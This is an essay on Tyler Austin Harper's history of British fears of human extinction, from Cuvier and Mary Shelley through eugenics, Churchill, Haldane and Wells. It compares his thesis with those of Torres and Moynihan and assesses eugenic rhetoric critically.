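# Tyler Austin Harper's history of the fear of human extinction

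## From fate to risk: human extinction in British thought, 1796 to 1900

Tyler Austin Harper, a literary scholar and staff writer at *The Atlantic*, studies the history of the idea that the human species could die out. Few Europeans took the idea seriously in 1800. By 1945, British novelists, biologists and philosophers had argued about it for more than a century, and Harper holds that their habits of thought still shape how people talk about nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence.

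Harper studied English at Haverford College in Pennsylvania, and he traces his interest in science fiction to a course there in which he read Octavia Butler's story "Bloodchild" (Haverford College, *Tyler Harper '14*). He completed a doctorate in comparative literature at New York University in May 2020 with a dissertation called "The Specter of Extinction: Environmental Nihilism in British Science Fiction (1800–1945)". The same year he became an assistant professor of environmental studies at Bates College in Maine, where his courses included one called "Extinction". He left before his tenure review to join *The Atlantic* (Evisions, *HEat Index, Issue 118*, 2026). Many readers now know him instead for his August 2026 essay on race and campus politics at Bates. Derek Thompson interviewed him about it in *Higher Education's Age of "Insufferable Hypocrisy"* (2026).

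Harper's book on extinction, *The Paranoid Animal: Human Extinction Before the Bomb*, does not appear to have come out by December 2026. An early biography at Syndicate, an online forum for scholars, lists the title as provisional and names no publisher. Harper discussed the research with the linguist John McWhorter in April 2024, and New Savanna's *Why We Started to Fear Extinction* (2024) described the book as forthcoming. A biography that the Federalist Society posted for a 2024 convention lists it as under contract with Princeton University Press. Without the book, readers have to piece together its argument from the dissertation, from articles in *Modern Language Quarterly*, *Science Fiction Studies* and *Paradoxa*, and from Harper's essays and interviews. His public statements explain the overall thesis clearly but give much less detail on particular novels.

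### Extinction and existential risk

Human extinction is the death of every member of the human species. An existential risk is a threat of either human extinction or a permanent loss of what humanity could become. A war that left a few million people alive but unable ever to rebuild would be an existential catastrophe, even though the species had survived.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to popularise the term "existential risk" in the early 2000s. In the review essay *Elites Against Extinction* (2021), Harper uses it to mean threats of extinction or permanent civilisational collapse. In *Unequal Survival*, his *Paradoxa* article on climate fiction, he limits it to threats to the survival of the species.

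For the nineteenth century, the contrast between fate and risk matters more. A risk may or may not come about, and somebody might be able to do something about it. The cooling of the sun would kill everyone still living on Earth, but to a Victorian who could imagine no way off the planet, it was inevitable, like old age, rather than a risk. Harper's history traces the shift from seeing extinction as something nobody could prevent to seeing it as something people might prevent.

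### From Cuvier to Darwin

In 1796 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier read a paper in Paris that compared the bones of living elephants with fossil ones. He showed that African and Indian elephants were separate species and that the Siberian mammoth differed from both. Earlier naturalists could suppose that an unfamiliar fossil belonged to an animal still living in some unexplored place, and Thomas Jefferson hoped that explorers would find such animals in the American interior. This explanation was hard to believe for an animal as large as an elephant. Cuvier concluded that a catastrophe had wiped out the mammoth. Over the following decades he developed the view that sudden upheavals had repeatedly wiped out species, a theory geologists later named catastrophism.

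Cuvier's evidence that mammoths had gone extinct did not by itself imply that humans could. He placed most of his upheavals before there were any people, and he thought that some people had survived the latest one. The inference from mammoths to humans requires a further premise, that humans are a species like the others and have no special protection.

On Harper's account, British writers of the Romantic period took that step in fiction, drawing on catastrophism for their idea of how a species ends. Their stories tended to present threats of extinction, as he told Bates College, as "absolute catastrophes that could not be avoided or prevented". Catastrophism lends itself to this view because people cannot foresee or prepare for an event that is sudden, enormous and unlike anything in ordinary experience.

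Harper argues that Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) changed this by making extinction "boring". Species disappear through ordinary changes that add up over very long periods. Because people might notice the early stages of such a slow process, extinction became a long-term risk that they could plan for and might counter with politics, science and technology.

Darwin plainly makes the first half of this argument. He describes extinction as the end of a long decline in numbers, often under pressure from better-adapted competitors. He compares a naturalist who accepts that species become rare but marvels when one vanishes to a man who finds sickness normal but suspects violence when the patient dies. The geologist Charles Lyell had already argued for gradual change in the 1830s, writing that ordinary causes had shaped the Earth over immense periods. But Darwin made extinction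 a regular part of how new species form.

The second half is much harder to find in the *Origin*. Darwin stresses how little anyone knows about what limits the numbers of a given species, which is a poor basis for forecasting. Near the end of the book he even offers some comfort, reasoning that we can expect life to have a long and secure future because no cataclysm has ever broken the chain of descent. But he adds that few living species will leave descendants in that future.

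Harper credits an influential group of Darwin's contemporaries and successors with the shift from seeing human extinction as "ordinary" to seeing it as "foreseeable", and then as "preventable". They accepted that humans were vulnerable animals but denied that they were merely one animal among the rest. They reasoned that only humans can worry about their evolutionary future, so only humans can protect it. Harper calls this outlook paranoid anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are always in danger of extinction and alone able to direct their own survival. The term explains the title of his book.

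### Mary Shelley's plague

In his Bates interview, Harper groups Mary Shelley, Edward Bulwer-Lytton and H. G. Wells as writers who imagined the natural world as the main danger to human life. He does not discuss their works individually there, and some fit his thesis better than others.

Shelley published *The Last Man* in 1826 and set it in the late twenty-first century. A plague spreads across the world, and the narrator, Lionel Verney, watches first his fellow Britons and then his family die, until he believes himself the only human left (Cameron 2012, *Mary Shelley's Malthusian Objections*). Shelley was following a fashion for last-man stories. Sussman (2003), in *Islanded in the World*, lists others, including an 1806 translation of a French novel by Grainville and Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816), in which the sun goes out. Sussman also observes that Verney is alone for barely twenty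 of the novel's nearly five hundred pages; most of the book is about people living together under a threat.

There is good evidence, independent of Harper, that these writers had Cuvier in mind. Byron wrote in the preface to his play *Cain* (1821) that he had partly adopted Cuvier's notion of a world destroyed several times before the creation of man. The critic Melissa Bailes argued in 2015 that the catastrophism of Cuvier and of the English geologist William Buckland is crucial to *The Last Man*, and that earlier critics had missed this because they looked mainly at the plague. Cettl (2017) sets out her case in a review. Kelling finds that Cuvier's theory competes in the novel with James Hutton's picture of an Earth without beginning or end and with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's view that species change into other species. A reader of Lamarck need not have thought of extinction as a violent end.

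Much in Shelley's plot supports Harper's view that nobody could have prevented the catastrophe. No doctor finds a cure and no country escapes. Shelley also mocks long-range forecasting through the astronomer Merrival, who calculates the state of the Earth a hundred thousand years ahead while the plague closes in on his own household.

Other parts of the book count against him. Ryland, the head of the English government, panics and abandons his post, and Verney's friend Adrian takes over and organises relief, which affects how people live and die. Paul (2024), in *The radical challenge of Mary Shelley’s The Last Man*, uses such material to argue that the plague opens room for cooperation and political engagement, and that the novel is more than a tale of unavoidable extinction. The ending also depends on bad luck, which is not quite the same thing as fate. The plague stops with four people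 left alive in the Alps. One, a child, dies of typhus, and two more drown in a storm after the survivors choose to sail for Greece, leaving Verney, so far as he knows, the last human alive.

*The Last Man* is most useful to Harper for discussing environmental nihilism, the idea in his dissertation's subtitle. He uses the term for the threat of meaninglessness that people feel when they see nature as indifferent to human existence. This involves two dangers, that nature may kill the species and that it may also undermine the moral picture in which the species had a special place. In that older picture, the world was made with human beings in view, so their hopes and duties had some backing outside themselves, which an indifferent world doesn't provide.

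Shelley comes close to dramatising this. Solnit, in *A Woman Out of Time*, points out that the plague is a natural event with no Last Judgment attached, and that other life continues to flourish without people. Wandering alone through Italy, Verney sees animals that still have mates and young, and he resents them for it. He calls nature "the enemy of all that lives" and heads for Rome to be among things that humans made. But he is describing hostility, which implies some interest in its victims, whereas Harper's definition refers to indifference.

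### Bulwer-Lytton, Wells and the rival species

Harper writes that early Darwinian science fiction was full of competition between species. Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race* (1871) is a clear example, and Literariness notes that readers have often taken it as a satire on Darwin's theory. The American narrator meets the Vril-ya, a people who live deep underground. They have wings and mechanical servants, and they control an energy called vril that can heal or destroy. They are polite, peaceful and rather dull. The satire is broadest when the narrator learns that their philosophers once quarrelled over whether their race descended from the frog or the frog from them.

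The Vril-ya expect to return to the surface one day, and they would clear away its inhabitants without malice, much as a farmer clears vermin. In this form of environmental nihilism, the beings that will replace humans are better than them by many of humanity's own standards, so even the moral argument for human survival looks weak.

Bulwer-Lytton's book combines a foreseeable danger, taken from the new biology, with the hopelessness of the old stories. The narrator returns home, falls ill, and writes his account because he thinks it his duty to forewarn his fellow men. A warning makes sense only if the danger lies ahead and somebody can see it. But he proposes no defence, calls the Vril-ya "our inevitable destroyers", and prays only for delay. The book also has an old-fashioned catastrophe in its background, since the ancestors of the Vril-ya went underground to escape a great flood.

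Wells, who had studied biology under Darwin's ally T. H. Huxley, made the general case that humans could go extinct in a short newspaper essay of 1894, "The Extinction of Man". He thought people found this incredible out of sheer egotism. He argued that dominant animals in the fossil record had fallen just when their dominance seemed complete, and suggested that giant crabs, large and clever relatives of the octopus, ants or new diseases might end human dominance. Harper's Darwinians understood extinction in the same way, as a regular event with identifiable causes. The essay contains almost nothing about prevention.

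*The Time Machine*, which Wells published the next year, is harder to reconcile with the thesis. Its traveller reaches the year 802,701 and finds humanity divided into two species, the childlike Eloi on the surface and the Morlocks, who live below and eat them. This counts as human extinction because every member of *Homo sapiens* is dead, though their descendants survive and nobody need have wiped the species out. The traveller thinks earlier generations made life so safe that strength and intelligence no longer helped anyone to survive. On his account, the conquest of nature ruined the species, whereas on the risk view it should save it. He then travels on for millions of years to a freezing beach under a dying red sun, where the last traces of life are disappearing.

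Nobody can prevent that ending, which Wells wrote thirty-six years after the *Origin*. It is the purest case of environmental nihilism among these books, because the sun has no intentions towards anyone. On the last page, the narrator says that if civilisation is bound to collapse upon its makers, people must "live as though it were not so". They will have to supply whatever meaning there is. Later critics have also read the novel in terms of inevitability, and *After Humanity*, an article that sets Wells beside Kurt Vonnegut and Clifford Simak, examines whether humanistic values can survive confrontation with that inevitability.

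The risk view does appear in Wells before 1900, in *The War of the Worlds* (1898). Bacteria kill the invading Martians without human help, but the narrator ends by considering how to prepare for another invasion. He wants astronomers to watch Mars so that gunners can destroy the next cylinder before the Martians climb out. "In any case, we should be prepared," he writes. His response combines foresight, a technical remedy and a call for organised action against a threat that might have ended the species.

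Wells wrote that passage and his image of the dying sun three years apart. In the shift Harper describes, risk therefore did not cleanly replace fate, at least in the nineteenth century. Wells could hold both outlooks, and which he used seems to have depended on whether people could do anything about the danger. They could guard against a rival species, but nobody in 1895 had a plan for the death of the sun.

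### When did the idea begin?

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of the same subject, begins it more than fifty years later than Harper does. In Salon's *We're all gonna die!*, Torres bases the account on a distinction between two senses of extinction. In the weak sense, humanity disappears and later returns. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes believed something like this: the Earth alternates between wet and dry phases, each wet phase drowns everyone, and people reappear when the land dries out. In the strong sense, extinction is permanent. Christianity later made even weak extinction nearly unthinkable, because Christians believed that each person had an immortal soul and that God's plan for the world could not go forward without people.

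Torres dates the first major break in thinking about human extinction to the middle of the nineteenth century and gives it two causes. Religious belief weakened among educated people, which made permanent extinction conceivable, and in the 1850s physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics, according to which usable energy runs down. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, concluded in 1852 that within a finite time the Earth must become unfit for human beings as they now are. The second law provided the first well-supported mechanism for extinction. Torres identifies three later breaks. The second came with the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s, though Harper places the corresponding change at Hiroshima. The third came with evidence in the 1980s and early 1990s that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and the fourth with the sense in the present century that worse is on the way.

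Torres acknowledges that people imagined the end of humanity before 1850, and mentions Edgar Allan Poe's story of a comet that sets the atmosphere on fire. But Torres does not count such scenarios as the start because little evidence supported them and few people took them seriously. Harper starts the story when science showed that any species could vanish and writers began to imagine that happening to their own. Other historians choose different starting points. Lisa Vox, whose book was reviewed in Undark, links the idea of a doomsday without God to the work of Lyell and Darwin, and Thomas Moynihan traces the discovery that humanity could go extinct to the Enlightenment.

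Torres and Harper disagree largely about what to measure. Torres asks when the belief became credible and common among educated people, while Harper asks when its images and arguments first took shape. The Romantics are weak evidence on Torres's question. Grainville's last-man story, for example, is still a Christian apocalypse, in which God sends Adam to persuade the final couple not to have children. Wells also provides evidence for Torres's view. As late as 1894, he complained that reviewers would tell any writer who put human extinction into a story that the theme was impossible.

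But Harper and Torres disagree about the order of events. Harper argues that people saw extinction first as certain and later as a risk, while Torres argues that the mid-century break made it seem certain. They also interpret the decline of catastrophism in opposite ways. Torres holds that scientists came to regard natural disasters as always local, which reassured people for well over a century that nature would not kill them all any time soon. Harper argues that the same preference for slow and ordinary causes allowed people to treat extinction as something to plan for.

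Both effects are possible, in different people. Most people could be complacent while a minority worried, and Harper's claim is about the minority. Still, the novels give his argument only limited support. Of the books here, only *The War of the Worlds* clearly treats human extinction as something to organise against, and the only measures it suggests are a telescope and some artillery. For a fuller version of the risk view, Harper turns to Darwin's cousin Francis Galton and the eugenics movement, whose members thought they knew what was endangering the species and proposed to act on it.

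## Eugenics and the good of the species, 1883 to 1945

Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, in *Inquiries into Human Faculty and Its Development*, to mean improving the human population by controlling who has children. In his 2021 essay for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Harper argues that this programme and the wish to prevent human extinction developed together. Novelists of the time imagined threats from rival species, but Harper says many British intellectuals thought humanity might be the greater danger to itself, because they believed the wrong people were having most of the children.

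### From Galton to Julian Huxley

Galton's own statement of his aims is fairly mild. In a summary that appeared under the misspelt title *Galston's Resume of Eugenics* (1915), he describes natural selection as a process of overproduction and mass death, and proposes to replace it with something "more merciful and not less effective". He wants people he considers unfit to have fewer children, and those he considers fit to marry early and have more. He aims to end waste and suffering, and does not mention human extinction in the summary.

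By 1909 the physician Caleb Saleeby was declaring that "eugenics is going to save the world". He worried about what he called racial poisons, such as alcohol and lead, which he thought harmed children through their parents. He wanted to keep prospective parents away from these poisons and to discourage people he judged unworthy from having children. Harper thinks this kind of ambition set the British movement apart from the American one, in which economic anxiety and nativism mattered more.

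After the First World War the worry was about birth rates, because richer families were having fewer children than poorer ones. If wealth reflects inherited ability, then ability becomes rarer in each generation, until a society has too few capable people to keep it going. F. C. S. Schiller, an Oxford philosopher, took this view in *Tantalus, or The Future of Man* (1924). He thought the human future was precarious because nobody knew whether the species would use its knowledge "to improve or to ruin itself", and he hoped to improve it through eugenics. A socialist reviewer, in *What is the Future of Civilisation?*, summarised him as saying that modern people were slightly inferior to their ancestors, and that the "best" elements were sterilising themselves by having small families.

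The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed a more ingenious mechanism for the decay of civilisations. He argued that couples with few children can spend more on each, so people who inherit a tendency to low fertility tend to rise in society. Talented people also rise, and when the two groups marry each other, ability becomes linked to low fertility and gradually dies out in the upper classes. Fisher asked in the title of a 1926 essay whether eugenics could solve this decay, and he thought it might. His remedy was family allowances. The historian Alex Aylward traces Fisher's campaign for them to this theory, and Riskin (2026), in *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, adds that the allowances were to rise with the parents' salary.

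The biologist Julian Huxley, a grandson of T. H. Huxley, also took salary as a rough measure of fitness. Riskin reports an example of his that shows the reasoning behind the fear. In it, three in every hundred labourers are outstanding and seven are defective, while the figures for professionals are the reverse. The two classes start out equal in size, so the outstanding and the defective each make up 5 per cent of the population. If the professionals merely replace themselves while the labouring class grows to four times its size, the outstanding fall to 3.8 per cent and the defective rise to 6.2 per cent.

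But however long the labourers go on multiplying, the shares can never pass 3 and 7 per cent, the labourers' own figures at the start. Huxley thought that movement between the classes would make things worse. Even so, the worst outcome his example allows is a nation entirely of people like the labourers of his day, who were in no danger of dying out.

Huxley (1936) nevertheless warned in *Eugenics and Society*, his Galton Lecture to the Eugenics Society that February, that humanity "will gradually destroy itself". Harper presents this as the consequence of failing to adopt eugenics, which is accurate but incomplete. Huxley does call for faster reproduction of "superior stocks", but he also says that this is impossible without a change in the social system, that dealing with "defectives" under the present system is at best a palliative, and that eugenists must learn from sociologists. He was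 certain of the disaster even though he had conceded earlier in the lecture that nobody can be sure which differences between groups are inherited, and thus that science could not yet reliably identify the people supposedly causing it.

Harper credits Huxley with opposing racial eugenics and the Nazi programme. In the lecture, Huxley calls Nordic supremacy a myth, but his criticism of German eugenic policy is milder. He expects many people to defend the policy's value even if some of the measures are "crude and unscientific", and his objection at that point is that a system ending in overpopulation and war would harm the stock in the long run.

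### Who is speaking in *Daedalus*?

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane read *Daedalus* to a Cambridge society in February 1923, and the book version had gone through nine American printings by June 1925. Its most notorious prediction is ectogenesis, the growing of embryos outside the womb. In a passage Harper quotes, Haldane writes that civilisation would have collapsed without it because of "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population".

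In *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, Haldane (1924) attributes these words to "a rather stupid undergraduate" reading an essay to his supervisor 150 years in the future. The undergraduate explains that France adopted ectogenesis first, that the Pope condemned it, and that fewer than 30 per cent of children in England are now "born of woman". He also mocks the early eugenists as earnest persons who discovered the existence of biology and tried to produce supermen with it.

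Harper is still right about the remedy. After the undergraduate has finished, Haldane says in his own voice that people will probably apply biology on roughly these lines, and that selective breeding may one day change character as quickly as institutions. He imagines election placards offering more musicians or, for one's great-grandchildren, a prehensile tail. Pinteric (2025), in *The Idea of Ectogenesis in Daedalus; or Science and The Future*, also interprets him as recommending ectogenesis as a means of selective breeding.

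Harper's claim about the danger is weaker. Haldane says elsewhere in the book that a worldwide collapse of civilisation would probably only postpone matters for a few thousand years, which is neither extinction nor a permanent loss. When Haldane wonders whether "man will survive his accessions of power", he means the power that science in general gives people. Harper also quotes the closing prediction that the scientist will grow proud of a "ghastly mission", but in context that mission is to destroy inherited morals and religion, and breeding is only one part of it.

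Haldane was an awkward fit as a eugenist. In a 1924 essay he refused to assume that heredity explained the mental differences between children of different classes, and according to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* he went on teaching this lesson for years. Riskin notes that he doubted whether economic success had anything to do with biological value. These doubts about class did not make him reliable on race, and she also quotes a 1932 passage in which he discusses Black Americans with startling callousness.

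The chain therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Harper makes. Most of the people in it feared the decline of a class, a nation or a civilisation, and described it in the language of the species. The clearest reference to literal extinction in Harper's essay comes from the novelist Olaf Stapledon, who said in a 1931 broadcast on "The Remaking of Man" that accidents might "disinfect the earth of the microbe, man". Stapledon was also an enthusiast for eugenics, so support for eugenics and talk of extinction did sometimes occur together, though less often than the list of names suggests.

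### The dispute with Moynihan

Harper wrote the essay as a review of Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020), which tells a much happier story than Harper's. Moynihan is an intellectual historian then affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. He asks why almost nobody worried about human extinction before the eighteenth century, and he thinks religion is only part of the answer, since some ancient materialists did not worry about it either.

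Moynihan mainly blames the principle of plenitude, the assumption that whatever can happen will happen, reliably and repeatedly. On this view, a species that vanished would eventually return. He made this case in a 2021 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*. He cited the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that the world would one day fall apart but denied that any kind of thing could have a last member.

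Moynihan (2020) argues in *Existential risk and human extinction* that three sciences broke the assumption. Geology revealed a catastrophic past, demography made humanity look like one precarious species among others, and probability theory let people reason about distant hazards. The change also gave people who understood it a moral reason to act, because extinction leaves nobody to put things right, whereas in a religious apocalypse God sorts the good from the bad whatever anyone does. Moynihan regards the discovery as a real gain in insight, and says he came to believe in progress by reading Enlightenment authors he had set out to dismantle.

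Harper complains that the word "eugenics" never appears in the 424 pages of Moynihan's book, an omission he calls "obviously intentional". Moynihan describes Haldane's eugenics as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution", and he presents ectogenesis as anticipating the radical feminist Shulamith Firestone without saying what Haldane wanted it for. Near the end, Moynihan recommends "bioenhancement" as the path to the future.

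The omission is hard to defend in a history that gives Haldane and Stapledon so much weight. But Harper doesn't prove that it was deliberate, and it doesn't undermine Moynihan's main thesis. Geology and probability theory could have made extinction thinkable by 1800 regardless of what Fisher said about the poor in 1926. The omission does more to weaken the moral half of Moynihan's history. Moynihan writes that humanity's vocation is to liberate itself from its own extinction. Huxley wrote in 1934 that "man can become the conscious trustee of Evolution". These ideas are nearly the same, and readers of *X-Risk* ought to know what Huxley wanted to do with his.

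Moynihan does not appear to have published a reply, but in the interview, which came out before the review, he said the book had given humanity "too much unique significance".

### Paranoid anthropocentrism

That shared thought is half of what Harper means by paranoid anthropocentrism, and the sense of constant danger is the other half. Each sounds reasonable enough by itself, but together they give somebody permanent permission to take emergency measures on everyone's behalf. Harper's article "Unequal Survival" examines how people invoke "the good of the species" to justify measures that fall on some groups much more than others.

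He reads three works with this in mind. In Alfonso Cuarón's film *Children of Men* (2006), no woman has given birth for eighteen years, and a British government that claims to be holding civilisation together locks refugees in cages. The first pregnant woman is an African refugee. In Jeanette Winterson's novel *The Stone Gods* (2007), people have ruined their planet, and the rich plan to move to a new one.

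Haldane's story "The Last Judgment" (1927) fits the definition best. Humans have used up the energy of the tides, which eventually brings the moon down on the Earth. Most are content to enjoy their lives and let the end come. A minority decides that individual people may die so long as mankind goes on. It breeds a new kind of human that can bear the heat and thin oxygen of Venus, wipes out the life already there, and settles the planet.

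Cuarón's film plainly condemns the cages, so it criticizes the ideology at least as much as it exemplifies it. Harper's term is more useful for describing a pattern of reasoning than for judging the works that contain it.

### What an ugly origin proves

Even if Harper is right about all of this history, the danger of extinction could still be real, and trying to prevent it could still be right. Whether an asteroid will hit the Earth does not depend on who first thought of looking for it. Similarly, statisticians still use methods that Fisher devised, and his opinions about the poor do not make those methods unreliable.

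The policy researcher David Manheim made roughly this reply to Harper and other critics in *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* (2021). Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future should be a leading moral priority. Manheim calls its links to racist and eugenic precedents "indisputable" and thinks they should worry people, but he sees them as a reason for care and continued argument rather than for giving up the work.

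The origins of a fear can matter, because a belief held mainly out of prejudice gives nobody else a reason to share it. The birth-rate scare looks like such a case, because it depended on treating income as a sign of good heredity, and Haldane was asking for the missing evidence at the time. Whether the same is true of a present-day fear depends on the evidence for that fear, not on the history of eugenics.

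Harper mostly accepts these limits. He says he does not want to paint today's researchers as "mustache-twirling villains", and he found Moynihan thoughtful and modest when they shared a panel. He points out that many of the eugenists were idealists, such as Haldane, who opposed imperialism and died an Indian citizen. Torres had written that Bostrom's philosophy contained everything needed for "a genocidal catastrophe", but Harper thought this a stretch and called the article "rather hyperbolic". Torres has since gone further, arguing in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023) that scientific racism is part of what drives longtermism.

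Harper's argument still raises two questions about power. One is who decides what counts as survival. The philosopher Anthony Ludovici wrote in 1926 that eugenic mating would secure "the survival of human life in a desirable form", which left someone to decide which form was desirable. The modern definition of existential risk requires a similar judgment, because it covers the loss of what humanity could become, and somebody has to decide which futures are worth having. These judgments can differ completely. Haldane's settlers on Venus believe they have saved mankind, but Torres would presumably say they had replaced it. Torres argues in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Truthdig, 2025) that the utopia some opponents of AI extinction hope for would itself almost certainly mean the end of our species.

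The eugenists' schemes nearly always placed the burden on the poor. Leonard Darwin, Charles's son and a president of the Eugenics Society, wanted tax rebates for larger families and, as Riskin notes, warned that officials must make sure no labourers received them. He also proposed that relief to poor families should stop at the third child. In the 1928 Galton Lecture, the physician Charles Bond told his audience that they "ought to welcome the extinction of the degenerate race", meaning people at the bottom of his own society.

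Nobody in the discussion under Manheim's post proposed anything of the kind, but the participants also disagreed about the harms. One argued that preventing extinction could hardly be racist, since extinction would kill non-white people along with everyone else. Another imagined the species surviving in bunkers that very rich and almost entirely white people had built for themselves. A third noted that donors and researchers had already moved from global health to the long-term future. Defenders of the shift answered that it benefits the poor on balance if future people count equally. That may be so, but nobody had asked the people who were giving something up, and they would not be the ones who benefit.

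## The panic of the 1920s and the arrival of the atomic bomb

While the eugenists feared slow decay, other writers in the same years feared that people would destroy themselves quickly, with weapons or machines. Schiller worried about both. *Tantalus* deals largely with heredity, but in it he also wrote that the best prophets of the day were afraid people would "use our knowledge to commit suicide". In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, published in *The New York Times* on 26 January 2024, Harper treats that sentence as a fair summary of the decade.

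### Two kinds of panic

Harper thinks apocalyptic fear is always around but spikes when science, technology or world politics changes quickly, and dies down as people get used to the change. He calls these spikes extinction panics, which are short, intense periods of pessimism about humanity's future, marked by the belief that people are beyond redemption and bound to destroy themselves. Someone who believes this has no reason to work for survival, so Harper asks whether such fears might be partly self-fulfilling.

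He also describes extinction panics as elite panics, meaning fears that powerful people create and spread during social change because they are anxious about keeping their position. In the 1920s, he says, these people included eugenicists, right-leaning politicians like Winston Churchill and socialist scientists like Haldane.

The phrase "elite panic" comes from the sociology of disasters, where it has a rather different meaning. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, observed that people nearly always attribute panic to the general public, and proposed looking at elites instead. Elites may fear that the public will panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. Clarke and Chess drew on their research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and called their argument "evocative, not definitive". Schneier (2013), in *Elite Panic*, quotes an interview in which Rebecca Solnit says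 elites tend to believe that only their power holds back a selfish and violent public. Her example is the commentators who believed false rumours of mass violence after Hurricane Katrina.

In this literature, leaders experiencing elite panic often withhold information, which *Scrap the Myth of Panic*, from The Scholar's Stage, attributes to distrust of the public. Harper's elites, by contrast, publish terrifying essays. In both senses of elite panic, the elites have a low opinion of human nature. Solnit's elites think the public will turn violent, and Harper's prophets think the species will kill itself. People can check whether violence broke out after a hurricane, but nobody in 1924 could check whether humanity was too vicious to survive. Harper's case therefore has to rest on what the prophets wrote and why.

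### How Churchill's essay ends

Churchill was out of Parliament when he published *Shall We All Commit Suicide?* in Nash's Pall Mall Magazine (1924). He opens by saying that the story of the human race is war, then says that mankind now has the tools for "its own extermination". Harper finds the essay full of "right-wing pathos" and sees little hope in it that people will be wise enough to save themselves.

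Much of Churchill's essay explains why the danger is new. He argues that people had always been ferocious but had lacked the means to kill on a large scale. A club kills one person at a time, and early armies starved or fell apart. By the twentieth century, states could feed and move millions of men. The war ended before the campaign planned for 1919, in which the Allies would have used thousands of aeroplanes and a gas that German masks could not stop, but every war office kept its plans. Churchill guesses what might come next, including pilotless aircraft steered by wireless, deliberately spread disease, and a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a township. Harper reads the bomb as an eerie foreshadowing of atomic weapons.

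Churchill's description of the likely result is less absolute than his title. An evenly matched war might "work the ruin of the world" and enormously reduce the number of people in it. If one side had a decisive scientific lead, it would enslave the other, and this seems to trouble him at least as much as extermination. In earlier ages, he writes, the "best and fittest stocks" won, whereas now a "base, degenerate, immoral race" might subjugate people far above it in quality. Harper doesn't quote this passage, but it is the best evidence in Churchill's essay for his idea of elite panic, because it shows a former Colonial Secretary afraid that people he considered inferior could use science to win.

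Churchill's ending supports Harper much less. Harper writes that Churchill concluded by asserting that the recent war might be "but a pale preliminary" of the horrors to come, but he leaves out what Churchill says about the League of Nations. In the original, the quoted words come at the end of a sentence about what to do. Churchill says that preventing the catastrophe should be humanity's highest priority, and that post-war exhaustion has given the nations a final chance. He says that anyone who wants to spare their children such disasters should first try to strengthen the League through agreements between the great powers. He thinks the League can't prevent the catastrophe in its present form, but he sees no other path to safety.

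Supporters of the League took the essay as a call to action. The historian David Freeman (2010), in *Coalition Frustrated, 1934-1939*, describes it as the first in a series of articles that Churchill wrote in support of the League. League officials reprinted it as a pamphlet in the United States and distributed more than 250,000 copies within two weeks. Churchill pointed this out to Lord Robert Cecil of the League of Nations Union, adding that he was "not so unregenerate as you suppose". But by December he was Chancellor of the Exchequer and argued against Britain taking on unlimited international obligations. He proposed regional agreements instead, which suggests that he did not think humanity was doomed.

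### Haldane on gas and the atom

Harper also quotes Haldane's claim that if people could use the forces inside the atom, only divine intervention could save humanity from "complete and peremptory annihilation". Harper takes this as agreement with Wells about where war was heading. The sentence comes from Haldane's short book *Callinicus: A Defence of Chemical Warfare* (1925), and in the next sentence Haldane begins to explain why the danger is remote. He wrote that nobody could build apparatus small enough to take a nucleus apart. Physicists could only bombard atoms with particles, of which perhaps one in a million hit, and he compared this to trying to open a safe by firing keys at it from a machine-gun a mile away. He expected the problem to still be unsolved when a successor of his was lecturing to holidaymakers on the moon.

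The bomb came twenty years later, well before anyone reached the moon. Haldane was wrong because he was overconfident, which is hard to count as evidence of a panic.

In much of the rest of the book, Haldane argues against alarm. By his figures, mustard gas caused 150,000 casualties in the British Army and killed fewer than one in forty of them, whereas shells killed one in three of theirs. He concluded that gas would make war shorter and less deadly. He also tested the claim that aircraft could wipe out a city with gas. In March 1918 the Germans fired 150,000 mustard gas shells into an area near Cambrai about the size of central London, and fifty soldiers died. Somebody had calculated that ten aeroplanes could poison London, but they had misplaced a decimal point, and the true figure was ten thousand. Haldane thought high explosives and fire were far more dangerous to cities, and the Second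 World War proved him right.

Haldane resembles the elites whom Clarke and Chess describe in one respect, because he expected a gas attack on London to cause "a first-class panic" among an ignorant public. But he wanted the government to consider issuing gas masks and teaching schoolchildren to use them, which would not have restricted information. He acknowledged that, as a biochemist, he belonged to a type of person who would become important if gas warfare returned, and he suspected that professional soldiers disliked anti-gas training because it did nothing for their importance. This was a struggle over status, but Haldane stood to gain status from the change.

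### Wells and the fear of machines

Wells fits Harper's portrait better. Harper quotes his prediction that, because people had failed to learn from the Great War, new wars would lead the human race to "complete extinction" or to a degradation beyond present understanding. Wells had written in this vein for years, and his 1914 novel *The World Set Free* included atomic bombs. But the atomic war in the novel leads to a world government, and Wells went on campaigning for one. *A Year of Prophesying* (Wells, 1925), a collection of fifty-five newspaper articles, opens with the one on the League of Nations and the federation of mankind. Harper also quotes Wells writing in 1928 that nature has always given species a choice between transformation and extinction. Wells expected disaster if nothing changed, but he kept proposing remedies, and the epitaph he suggested for himself, "I told you so. You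 damned fools", makes sense only if people could have acted on his warnings.

Other writers feared machines. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a factory produces artificial workers who rise up and wipe out humanity. Čapek called them robots, after a Czech word for forced labour. Harper connects the play with present fears of AI and quotes a character who warns that the robots already know they are superior and hate everything human. That warning could also come from a factory owner facing a strike. Solnit, in the interview that Schneier quotes, says elites have feared urban insurrection since the nineteenth century, and Čapek's play appeared three years after the Russian Revolution. The play illustrates the fear of losing one's place to the people below much better than Haldane's book does, although it also satirises the factory's directors.

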